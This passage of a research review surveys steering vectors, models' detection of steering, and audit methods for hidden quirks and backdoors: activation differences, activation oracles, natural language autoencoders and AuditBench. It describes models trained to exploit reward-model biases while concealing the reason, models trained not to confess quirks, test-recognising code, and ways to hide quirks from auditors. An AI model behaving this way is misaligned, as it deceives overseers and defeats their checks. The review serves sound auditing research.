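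The groups differ more on how robust the effect is. Macar and colleagues argue that a general push towards "yes" can't explain detection, because reversing a detected vector would then always stop the detection. They tested the difference between the vectors for two well-detected concepts, and for 23.3% of pairs it triggered detection in both directions. Lederman and Mahowald also found little sign of a general bias, but their results were weaker when they asked questions closely resembling the one about injection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at a layer where its answers about itself stood out, the steered model reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. Real detection seems to remain at some layers, but a raw detection rate without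 such comparisons could greatly overstate it.

In smaller models, a general bias towards answering "Yes" may fully explain why steered models say they notice the steering. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B raised the probability of "Yes" just as much for questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" as for questions about whether it was being steered.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, ask models to locate an injection instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They mark ten tokens in a prompt, add a concept vector at one of them or at none, and ask the model which one it was. They score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot use its own text as evidence. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10%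 for a random choice of position. Small models therefore have some access to an injection. But when there was no injection, they correctly answered "none" only 63% to 89% of the time. These results also overstate typical performance, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test.

Most of these experiments can't show whether the model detects steering itself or just an unusual internal state, because steering was the only unusual thing in them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations from outside. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when the researchers told them to distinguish the two. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly still counts as introspection if the report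 depends on the internal change. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a detector that responds to odd prompts would be much less useful for finding steering.

### Training a model to detect steering

In Gemma, removing the direction responsible for refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which also suppresses correct reports. They also trained a single vector to add permanently to the model's activations, which increased detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false positives.

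*Steering Awareness* fine-tunes seven chat models to report injections. The researchers trained the models on vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector, and the model had to name the concept. The other half called for a negative answer and contained no vector, a random vector or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the new concepts and named 71.2% correctly. Before training, it detected 7.9%. None of the seven models gave a false positive in the main test, but the lowest detection rate, from Llama 3 8B, was 43.3%.

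The paper explains why detection should be learnable with a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here αv is the vector that steering adds, and Σ describes how much activations normally vary across prompts in each direction. The ratio compares the change from steering with the ordinary variation along the same direction. For example, if activations vary along v with a standard deviation of 2, independently of other directions, adding 6 along v gives a ratio of 3.

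The formula assumes that the activations follow a normal distribution and that steering moves its centre without changing its spread. Under these assumptions, the best possible test subtracts the expected activations, gives most weight to the directions that normally vary least, and measures how far the remainder points along v. It reports steering when this measurement exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold allows 1% false positives, the test catches 9% of steered cases at a ratio of 1, 37% at 2 and 95% at 4. Detection should therefore rise steeply once steering is strong enough, and in Gemma 2 9B it rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

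The best test also depends on the direction of v, so a detector trained on one kind of vector may miss others. The researchers made vectors in several other ways, rescaled them to the same length, and compared their directions with the training method's:

| Source of the vector | Cosine similarity to the training method | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
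| Logistic regression, a classifier | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression, another statistical fit | 0.70 | 64% |
| Direction of greatest variation | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Someone who wanted to avoid detection could choose a vector that points away from the training directions, if it still steered well. But the models failed completely on random vectors partly because the researchers had trained them to answer no to those vectors. A different training set might produce a broader detector.

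Detecting the vector didn't help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of the models towards a plausible wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. After detection training, all five gave the wrong answer more often. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 in Gemma 2 9B, where the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

Detecting steering may not be what made the trained models easier to mislead, because two other differences could have contributed. At high strengths the original models often wrote gibberish, which doesn't count as the wrong answer. More than half of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent at the highest strength, while the trained models stayed fluent. Fine-tuning had also damaged the trained models' other abilities. Gemma's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school-level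 maths problems. Testing a model fine-tuned to the same extent on something unrelated would help separate these causes. The results show that a model can report steering without correcting for it. According to the researchers, the signal that produces the report does not feed back in a way that cancels the steering.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

McKenzie and colleagues studied whether models resist steering without being trained to. They asked models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, and boosted an unrelated SAE feature on every token of the answer. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. They used another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, to find where the steered model explicitly started again and to score each attempt separately.

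In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was explaining probability while a feature for body positions was turned up. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second still included an irrelevant law from optics.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% its last attempt scored higher than its first. The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. The 3.8% includes any improvement, however small, but excludes answers that drifted back to the question without an explicit restart.

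A standing instruction to stop and return to the question after going off-topic raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of successful correction to 14.8% of answers. The increase came from more frequent restarts, which rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, though about half of them still failed to improve the answer. First attempts scored about the same as before, so the instruction didn't prevent the initial drift. About 85% of answers still showed no successful correction, which is some of the best available evidence on whether a fixation would survive a request to stop.

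McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the restarts depend on the model detecting changes in its activations. They took the openings of steered answers in which the model had later corrected itself, and had an unsteered copy continue them as its own. The copy started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. Its corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% for the steered model. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer. Lindsey's "bread" experiment suggests this may be because off-topic text seems less out of place when the activations already contain its topic.

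A second control concerns what happens after the restart. The steered model might stay on topic simply because its most recent sentences are on topic. To check this, the researchers compared three continuations, all written under steering and scored for relevance:

| What came before the scored text | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering, as long as the correction | 30.4 |
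| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction, internal mechanisms that resist steering, or both. Selection could also explain part of the rest. The comparison used 447 recovery episodes, and if these included only successful ones, as the definition of the rate suggests, the researchers chose the restarts partly because they went well, which was not true of the continuations in the second row.

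Some evidence suggests that internal mechanisms contribute to the restarts. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and switching off similar random features did not reduce successful corrections. But the 26 features were a mixed group, and McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit. When they trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often but was no more likely to succeed.

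### Whether steering will stop working

If larger models recover more often, steering might eventually fail. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* forecasts this for methods that add a single vector. It mainly discusses steering models so that they don't recognise they are being tested, a use that developers might come to rely on.

Its best argument is that the usable range of steering strengths could disappear as models improve. A model recovers when steering is too weak and loses its abilities when steering is too strong. If better models can recover from stronger steering, the lower limit will rise, and it will eventually meet the upper limit if that stays where it is. The post cites the recoveries in Llama 3.3 70B as an early sign of this. It also notes how quickly models' ability to recognise tests grew. The first notable case was in March 2024, and by February 2026 the ability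 had become a serious problem for outside evaluators.

The post includes a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author built a vector from one sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon, ending in either "owl" or "hawk". The aim was to make each model call the bird an owl without losing the ability to solve five simple coding problems. This worked in the smaller models, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions showed the same trend in the three smallest models.

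This is weak evidence for the forecast. The larger models broke down instead of recovering, so the experiment doesn't show the kind of resistance that the argument depends on. They may also have learned the facts better. In the discussion below the post, the author suspects that large models store such facts more redundantly and that false facts may be especially hard to steer towards. The vectors were also very simple. Davarmanesh and colleagues made one small model far easier to steer just by extracting the vectors differently, so results from one basic method can't show that a model resists steering in general. One commenter reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters with a method that steers by changing the weights instead.

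Other evidence on model size is mixed. Beaglehole and colleagues concluded that larger models are easier to steer, but this is not yet well established. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that in Pythia, a family of small research models, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, but levelled off from 2.8 billion. But McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which contrast vectors became less effective in larger Llama 2 models.

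The forecast that steering will soon fail is plausible for a simple vector that has to override a fact a large model knows well, but there is little reason yet to expect this for topics and traits. In the best case so far, a model explicitly instructed to correct itself recovered in about one answer in seven. A better test would record whether larger models recover or break down when steering fails.

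### The model's own report as an alarm

An operator who suspects that someone is steering its model could ask the model. A yes would be a reason to investigate, but current false-positive rates are too uncertain for the answer to trigger an alarm automatically. Even if the true rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false positives in 100 trials. Lederman and Mahowald ran 30 trials on Qwen without injection, and in that many trials a true rate of almost 10% would have the same chance of producing none. At a rate of 1%, a service that asked the question in a million conversations a day would get 10,000 false alarms. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that unusual prompts would add more.

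Repeating the question helps in some cases. A steered service such as Golden Gate Claude usually applies the same vector in every conversation, so an auditor can ask many times and compare the answers with those of an unsteered copy. If the model detects the vector 20% of the time, there is about a 99% chance of at least one yes in 20 attempts. But repetition will not help with a vector like the one for "monuments", which Gemma never detected, so getting only noes is weak evidence that a model is unsteered.

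Someone who steers a model already controls its activations, so they may also be able to stop it from reporting the steering. Zou and colleagues reset 32 attention heads, 3% to 4% of the total, to their values from a run without injection. This made the models answer "none" more often, even though the injected vector was still present.

An operator with access to the running system could check the activations for steering instead of relying on the model's answer. A separate program could run the test behind the signal-to-noise formula on those activations without retraining the model or damaging its other abilities. The program would need a record of normal activations and some idea of which directions to check.

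## Reading a trained-in quirk from activations

When a quirk is trained into a model's weights, there is no steering code or stored vector for an auditor to find. But if the training has much the same effect as adding a steering vector, the auditor may be able to recover that vector and use it to identify the quirk.

### Whether training acts like a steering vector

Let h be the original model's residual-stream vector for a token, and H the fine-tuned model's vector for the same token at the same layer. If fine-tuning did nothing except steer, then

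H = h + αv

on every token of every text. Subtracting h from H would always give αv.

Fine-tuning can give the same model both ordinary steering and conditional quirks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, interpret a single neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The neuron computes a number from the text, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the residual stream. This number plays the same role as the switch g in conditional activation steering. The effect is ordinary steering if fine-tuning makes the neuron active on every text, and a conditional quirk if the neuron becomes active only when someone asks about, for example, shoes.

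Averaging the change in activations over ordinary text mostly shows the part that is constant across tokens. If a change adds a vector of length 10 on every token, the average has length 10, but if it adds the same vector on only one token in 1,000, the average has length 0.01.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a clear constant part in models trained on a single subject, and tested whether those models use it. They took the average difference between the two models, rescaled it to a direction u of length 1, and gave the fine-tuned model the original model's amount of that direction:

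H′ = H − (u · H − u · h)u

For example, suppose h = (2, 1, 0), H = (2.5, 4, 4) and u = (0, 0.6, 0.8). H and h differ by 5 along u, so the swap gives H′ = (2.5, 1, 0). This removes the constant vector but leaves the change of 0.5 in the first entry. If fine-tuning had only added a multiple of u, the swap would have restored h exactly.

The researchers did this in three small models trained on documents about false facts. All three became worse at predicting those documents, much more than when the researchers swapped along random differences between the original model's own activations. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the training documents all share one subject and the model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time.

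This is good evidence that narrow training includes something like steering. It doesn't show that the constant vector is the whole quirk, because the test measures prediction errors, not whether the model stops treating the false fact as true. Chat training is broader and changes a model's behaviour enormously, yet Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of it in the average differences.

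### Subtracting the original model

To turn the constant part into a method of detection, Minder and colleagues assumed that the auditor has both models but none of the fine-tuning data. The method has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and record the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
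3. Decode each average by inserting it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and note which words it then favours.
4. Add the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests, at the highest strength that leaves the text coherent.

In the last step, the auditor deliberately turns a faint quirk into a fixation. One of the test models was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had acquired a preference for cats from training data made up only of number sequences, so searching that data for the word "cat" would have found nothing. Decoding the model's activation differences gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

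The researchers tested the method on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave reckless advice on medicine, sport or money, six gave hints about a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. GPT-5, as the auditor, described what each model had learned, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly meant that the auditor had found the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

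| What the auditor had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Differences and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to both models, no differences | 39% | 1% |

The differences therefore revealed the subject far more often than questions did, but usually not the details. For ten models trained on false facts, the auditor did about as well when each model was compared with a version from before chat training instead of its exact predecessor, even though the differences then also included the effects of chat training.

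The main objection is that these test models are unusually easy to read. A developer rarely trains a model on 40,000 documents about one false fact and nothing else. When Minder and colleagues mixed in ordinary web text, even 4,000 extra documents weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, the auditor's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. The small Llama model also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, but the drop was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Someone who wants to hide a quirk can therefore erase much of the trace simply by adding web text, and still keep most of the effect.

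Training a finished chat model on invented documents also has side effects that an auditor could notice by asking questions. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, gave Qwen3-14B several quirks in this way. The model's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is a real person rose from 1% to 55%, though the training documents had nothing to do with him. The researchers then trained the base model, the version from before chat training, and added the resulting change in weights to the chat model. This brought the figure down to 25% and did less damage to the consistency of the model's preferences. The quirks were somewhat weaker, particularly in Llama 3.3 70B before a second stage of training. Detection methods that work on test models made by training the chat model directly may do worse on models made this way.

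### Activation oracles

The decoding step in the comparison gives the auditor a list of words to interpret. An activation oracle gives answers in sentences. It is a language model that researchers have trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a question preceded by placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector, and add the vectors at those positions after the second layer:

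h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This is the steering equation, with the strength set so that the added vector is as long as the existing activation vector. The oracle is trained to answer questions about the vectors used to steer it.

Its training data consists of about a million examples of three kinds. Some use activations from a conversation with a system prompt and ask about that prompt, such as what tone the assistant has. Others ask yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest ask for the words just before or after the passage the activations came from, so researchers can make these examples from any text. Training took 10 hours on one high-end processor for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours for Llama 3.3 70B.

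The oracle was trained only on the original model's activations, but Karvonen and colleagues used it on fine-tuned copies. In the hardest test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In two of three tests of this kind, the oracle matched or beat the best method based on prompting alone.

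General chat data made up 90% of the training data for the secret-word models, so some information survives heavy mixing. However, the activations came from prompts that asked the model for its secret, not from random web text. Such prompts would also activate parts of a quirk that stay off elsewhere, but an auditor who doesn't know what to ask about can't write them.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the before-and-after differences for six models trained on an equal mix of reckless advice and chat data. They asked it the same open question each time, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?". An auditing agent using the oracle's answers averaged 2 out of 5, the same as an agent using Minder and colleagues' decoding and steering. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice. The oracle took less effort to use because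 it didn't require a search for the right steering strength.

An oracle may answer correctly just by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. Secrets that never appear in the text are a fairer test. In one such test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. The oracle identified attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time in the open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy did so about 5% of the time in the open models.

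An oracle's answer doesn't show when it is wrong, because the oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty. An auditor who asks "Is this model obsessed with bridges?" also suggests an answer to the oracle. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers at once and stronger injection, but predicts that a better unsupervised training task would bring the largest gains.

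### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic introduced a method in May 2026 that needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one module to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the description leaves something important out, the rebuilt vector will be wrong. One round of training works like this:

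1. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the layer under study, reads only the description and produces a vector.
3. The program measures the squared distance between this vector and the original activation.
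4. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that distance, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small distances.

The score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.5 and the average squared reconstruction error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

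A private code would satisfy this objective as well as readable text, and early runs without initial training on summaries sometimes degenerated into garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which is asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

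The researchers also used five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, but some gains were small. For example, the score of the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so they show that the descriptions improve with training but don't establish that they are better than other methods.

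Steering provides stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed every mention of the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and steered with the difference. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house", though steering succeeded only about half the time. In another experiment, the researchers steered Opus 4.6 with a vector for being tested. Adding the vector made descriptions mention a test more often, and subtracting it made them mention one less often, even where the model's answers didn't mention one.

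The method also helped explain an accidental quirk in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the request into English but not the answer, and they found such examples in the data.

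### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted hidden objective. The model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during chat training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal the reason. To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws in reward models, not just notice the chocolate in its recipes.

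Agents with the autoencoder could do this without any access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and read descriptions that connected the chocolate with reward-model bias. Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study, even in response to general questions. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of general data did not reliably help. However, when agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, a plain search worked well and the new method added nothing.

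The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found, but mainly helped them explain quirks they had already seen. The choice of layer also mattered. When an autoencoder was trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, its output mentioned specific biases but not the reward models that connect them. The autoencoder started from the weights of the model under audit, so its success doesn't show that an outsider without those weights could repeat it.

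### Invented explanations

The descriptions often contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Most false claims were related to the passage, and claims about its general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations.

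Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a claim is more likely to be true. True claims recur more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them usually makes the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones does. Both patterns are clearer on average than in individual cases. They also come from studying claims about the text, which are easier to verify than a claim that a model "wants" to please a reward model, and the verbaliser learned its style from another model's guesses about such things. The Russian case is convincing mainly because the training data confirmed it.

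False details in the descriptions matter less when an auditor is looking for a fixation, because the evidence is a theme that recurs across unrelated prompts. For example, descriptions of activations from tax questions, recipes and computer code might all mention bridges. The auditor would still need to compare them with descriptions for the same prompts from a model without the quirk, because the verbaliser may tend to mention certain subjects regardless of which model it describes.

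The computation required limits how widely auditors can use the method. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or about 576 processor hours. Describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, since each description can be up to 500 tokens long.

### Backdoors and unknown triggers

A backdoor is an extreme conditional quirk in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Activations averaged over ordinary text will therefore contain almost no trace of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

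In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that they had tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering. They first used a general-purpose direction taken from a probe, a simple classifier that measures activations along a direction. Anthropic had built this probe from six questions to detect models with backdoors. Steering along its direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user worried about a backdoor doesn't know its trigger.

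This result is about control, so it doesn't show that the probe fails to detect backdoors. A direction can reveal a state without being a good way to change it, which fits Hewitt's warning against treating directions as concepts. But the result does mean that an operator can't apply one standard vector to a suspicious model and consider it safe.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the auditor knows the bad action and wants to find out what triggers it. They learned steering vectors that produce the action without the trigger, then compared these vectors with SAE features to guess the trigger's meaning. This worked in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

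*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the action in advance. It relies on the tendency of models with backdoors to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text, tests pieces of it for the unusual attention patterns and outputs that triggers cause, and returns a ranked list of candidate triggers. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A trigger that makes the model subtly more flattering would be harder to find.

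### What each method needs

| Method | Original model | Access to the suspect model | Prior knowledge of the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after differences | Yes, or an earlier version | Activations, and the ability to steer | None |
| Activation oracle | Yes, to train the oracle | Activations | A question to ask, which can be general |
| Natural language autoencoder | No | Weights and activations | None, though a prompt that brings out the quirk helps |
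| Steering along a trigger direction | No | Activations, and the ability to steer | The trigger |
| Vectors learned from a bad action | No | Weights and activations | The action |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | Model files | None, but there must be a trigger |

Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says that detecting tampering reliably requires comparing a model with its original weights (quoted in Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a way to find behaviours added by fine-tuning, which requires the open model that the suspect model started from but not the fine-tuning data. Shone and Dunlap compare the two models neuron by neuron and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

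Comparison works less well when the suspect model also has legitimate changes. Harabor and colleagues point out that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction behind refusals. All of them differ from their originals, so a difference alone doesn't show whether one also contains a backdoor. Comparison also can't find a quirk that the original model already had, because subtraction cancels whatever the two models share. An auditor who suspects the original needs an older version to compare it with, or a method that needs only one model.

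## How well audits find hidden quirks

Testing a model for a known quirk mostly means counting how often the quirk appears and comparing that rate with an unmodified model's. In an alignment audit, the auditor is looking for a behaviour that nobody has described to them, so they have to guess what it is before they can count how often it appears.

People carried out the first audits of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to find it succeeded. People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later studies used AI agents instead.

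### The AuditBench models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 test models for such agents to investigate. All of them are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 quirks. Three examples show how much the quirks differ:

- Flattery: the model always flatters the user, in a way that suits the conversation.
- Contextual Optimism: the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else.
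- Increasing Pep: the model becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on, so a tester who sends only single requests can't see the change.

The researchers implanted each quirk in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that show the quirk, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the quirk.

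Many of the resulting models admitted their quirk when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected confessions, had another model rewrite them without the admissions, and trained the test models on the rewritten answers. Half of the models only learned to imitate these answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The other half were trained with KTO, which also makes the original confessions less likely, and they confessed less often than the SFT models. With 14 quirks, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession, there were 56 models in total.

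The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold conversations, and in most settings it also gets one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must name ten possible quirks, and another model checks whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 settings and ran the agent 16 times on each model in every setting, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

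Every run ends in ten guesses, so an agent that put flattery on every list would be right about all four flattery models without examining them. And because every model has a quirk, the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report a quirk in an unmodified model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that included benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But a method that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both.

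### What helped the agent

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the quirk |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, operated by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Test conversations collected in advance by Petri, an auditing program | 30.9% |
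| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. In the automated versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them and gives the agent the results.

The 58.0% for automated text completion averages two very different results. The agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on document-trained models but only about 31% on transcript-trained ones (calculated from the average). This is probably because the document-trained models had learned from thousands of documents describing the quirk, and they write similar material when given raw text to complete. A developer who trains in a quirk by accident probably won't have written documents about it, so 31% is the better guide to such cases. On models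 with both transcript training and KTO, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Both steering tools show the agent a normal and a steered answer to the same message. One uses a contrast vector for honesty. The other uses a vector built by contrasting two versions of the same confession prompts, one where the answer already begins with words that invite an admission and one where it begins with a bland phrase such as "I'd be happy to help with that." Steering with the confession vector and activation oracles each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 quirks. That is a weak result on its own, since a tool that made no difference could do as well up to 40% of the time.

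Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models. Across five such tools, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT, but fell by about 3.5 percentage points on KTO models.

The poor result for honesty steering may be specific to the vector, which came from a single pair of answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used a vector built from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and a user asked about it. It also steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. An investigator using this tool found the quirk in about 80% to 90% of cases on document-trained models. Herbster and colleagues give about 40% for the original tool on the same models, but AuditBench's figures imply about 29% for those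 with SFT, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They report no results for transcript-trained models.

### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a classifier that knew the quirk judged whether the tool's output pointed to it. Some tools did well on such tests but still failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

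Agents often don't use a tool they are given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. Automation helps because the agent no longer has to decide whether to use a tool or what text to supply.

A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to check ideas from the summaries. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found the Animal Welfare quirk in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Honesty steering distracted the agent in a different way, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent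 spent its time investigating them. This is a practical consequence of what Kocielnik and colleagues had found with risk-taking, that steering can change a model's description of itself without changing its behaviour.

The last cause is that an agent can have evidence of a quirk and still guess wrong. When the quirk was writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, an SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. For Increasing Pep, Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but agents attributed it to sycophancy. The classifier would have easily recognised both examples, because it was set up to look for a specific quirk.

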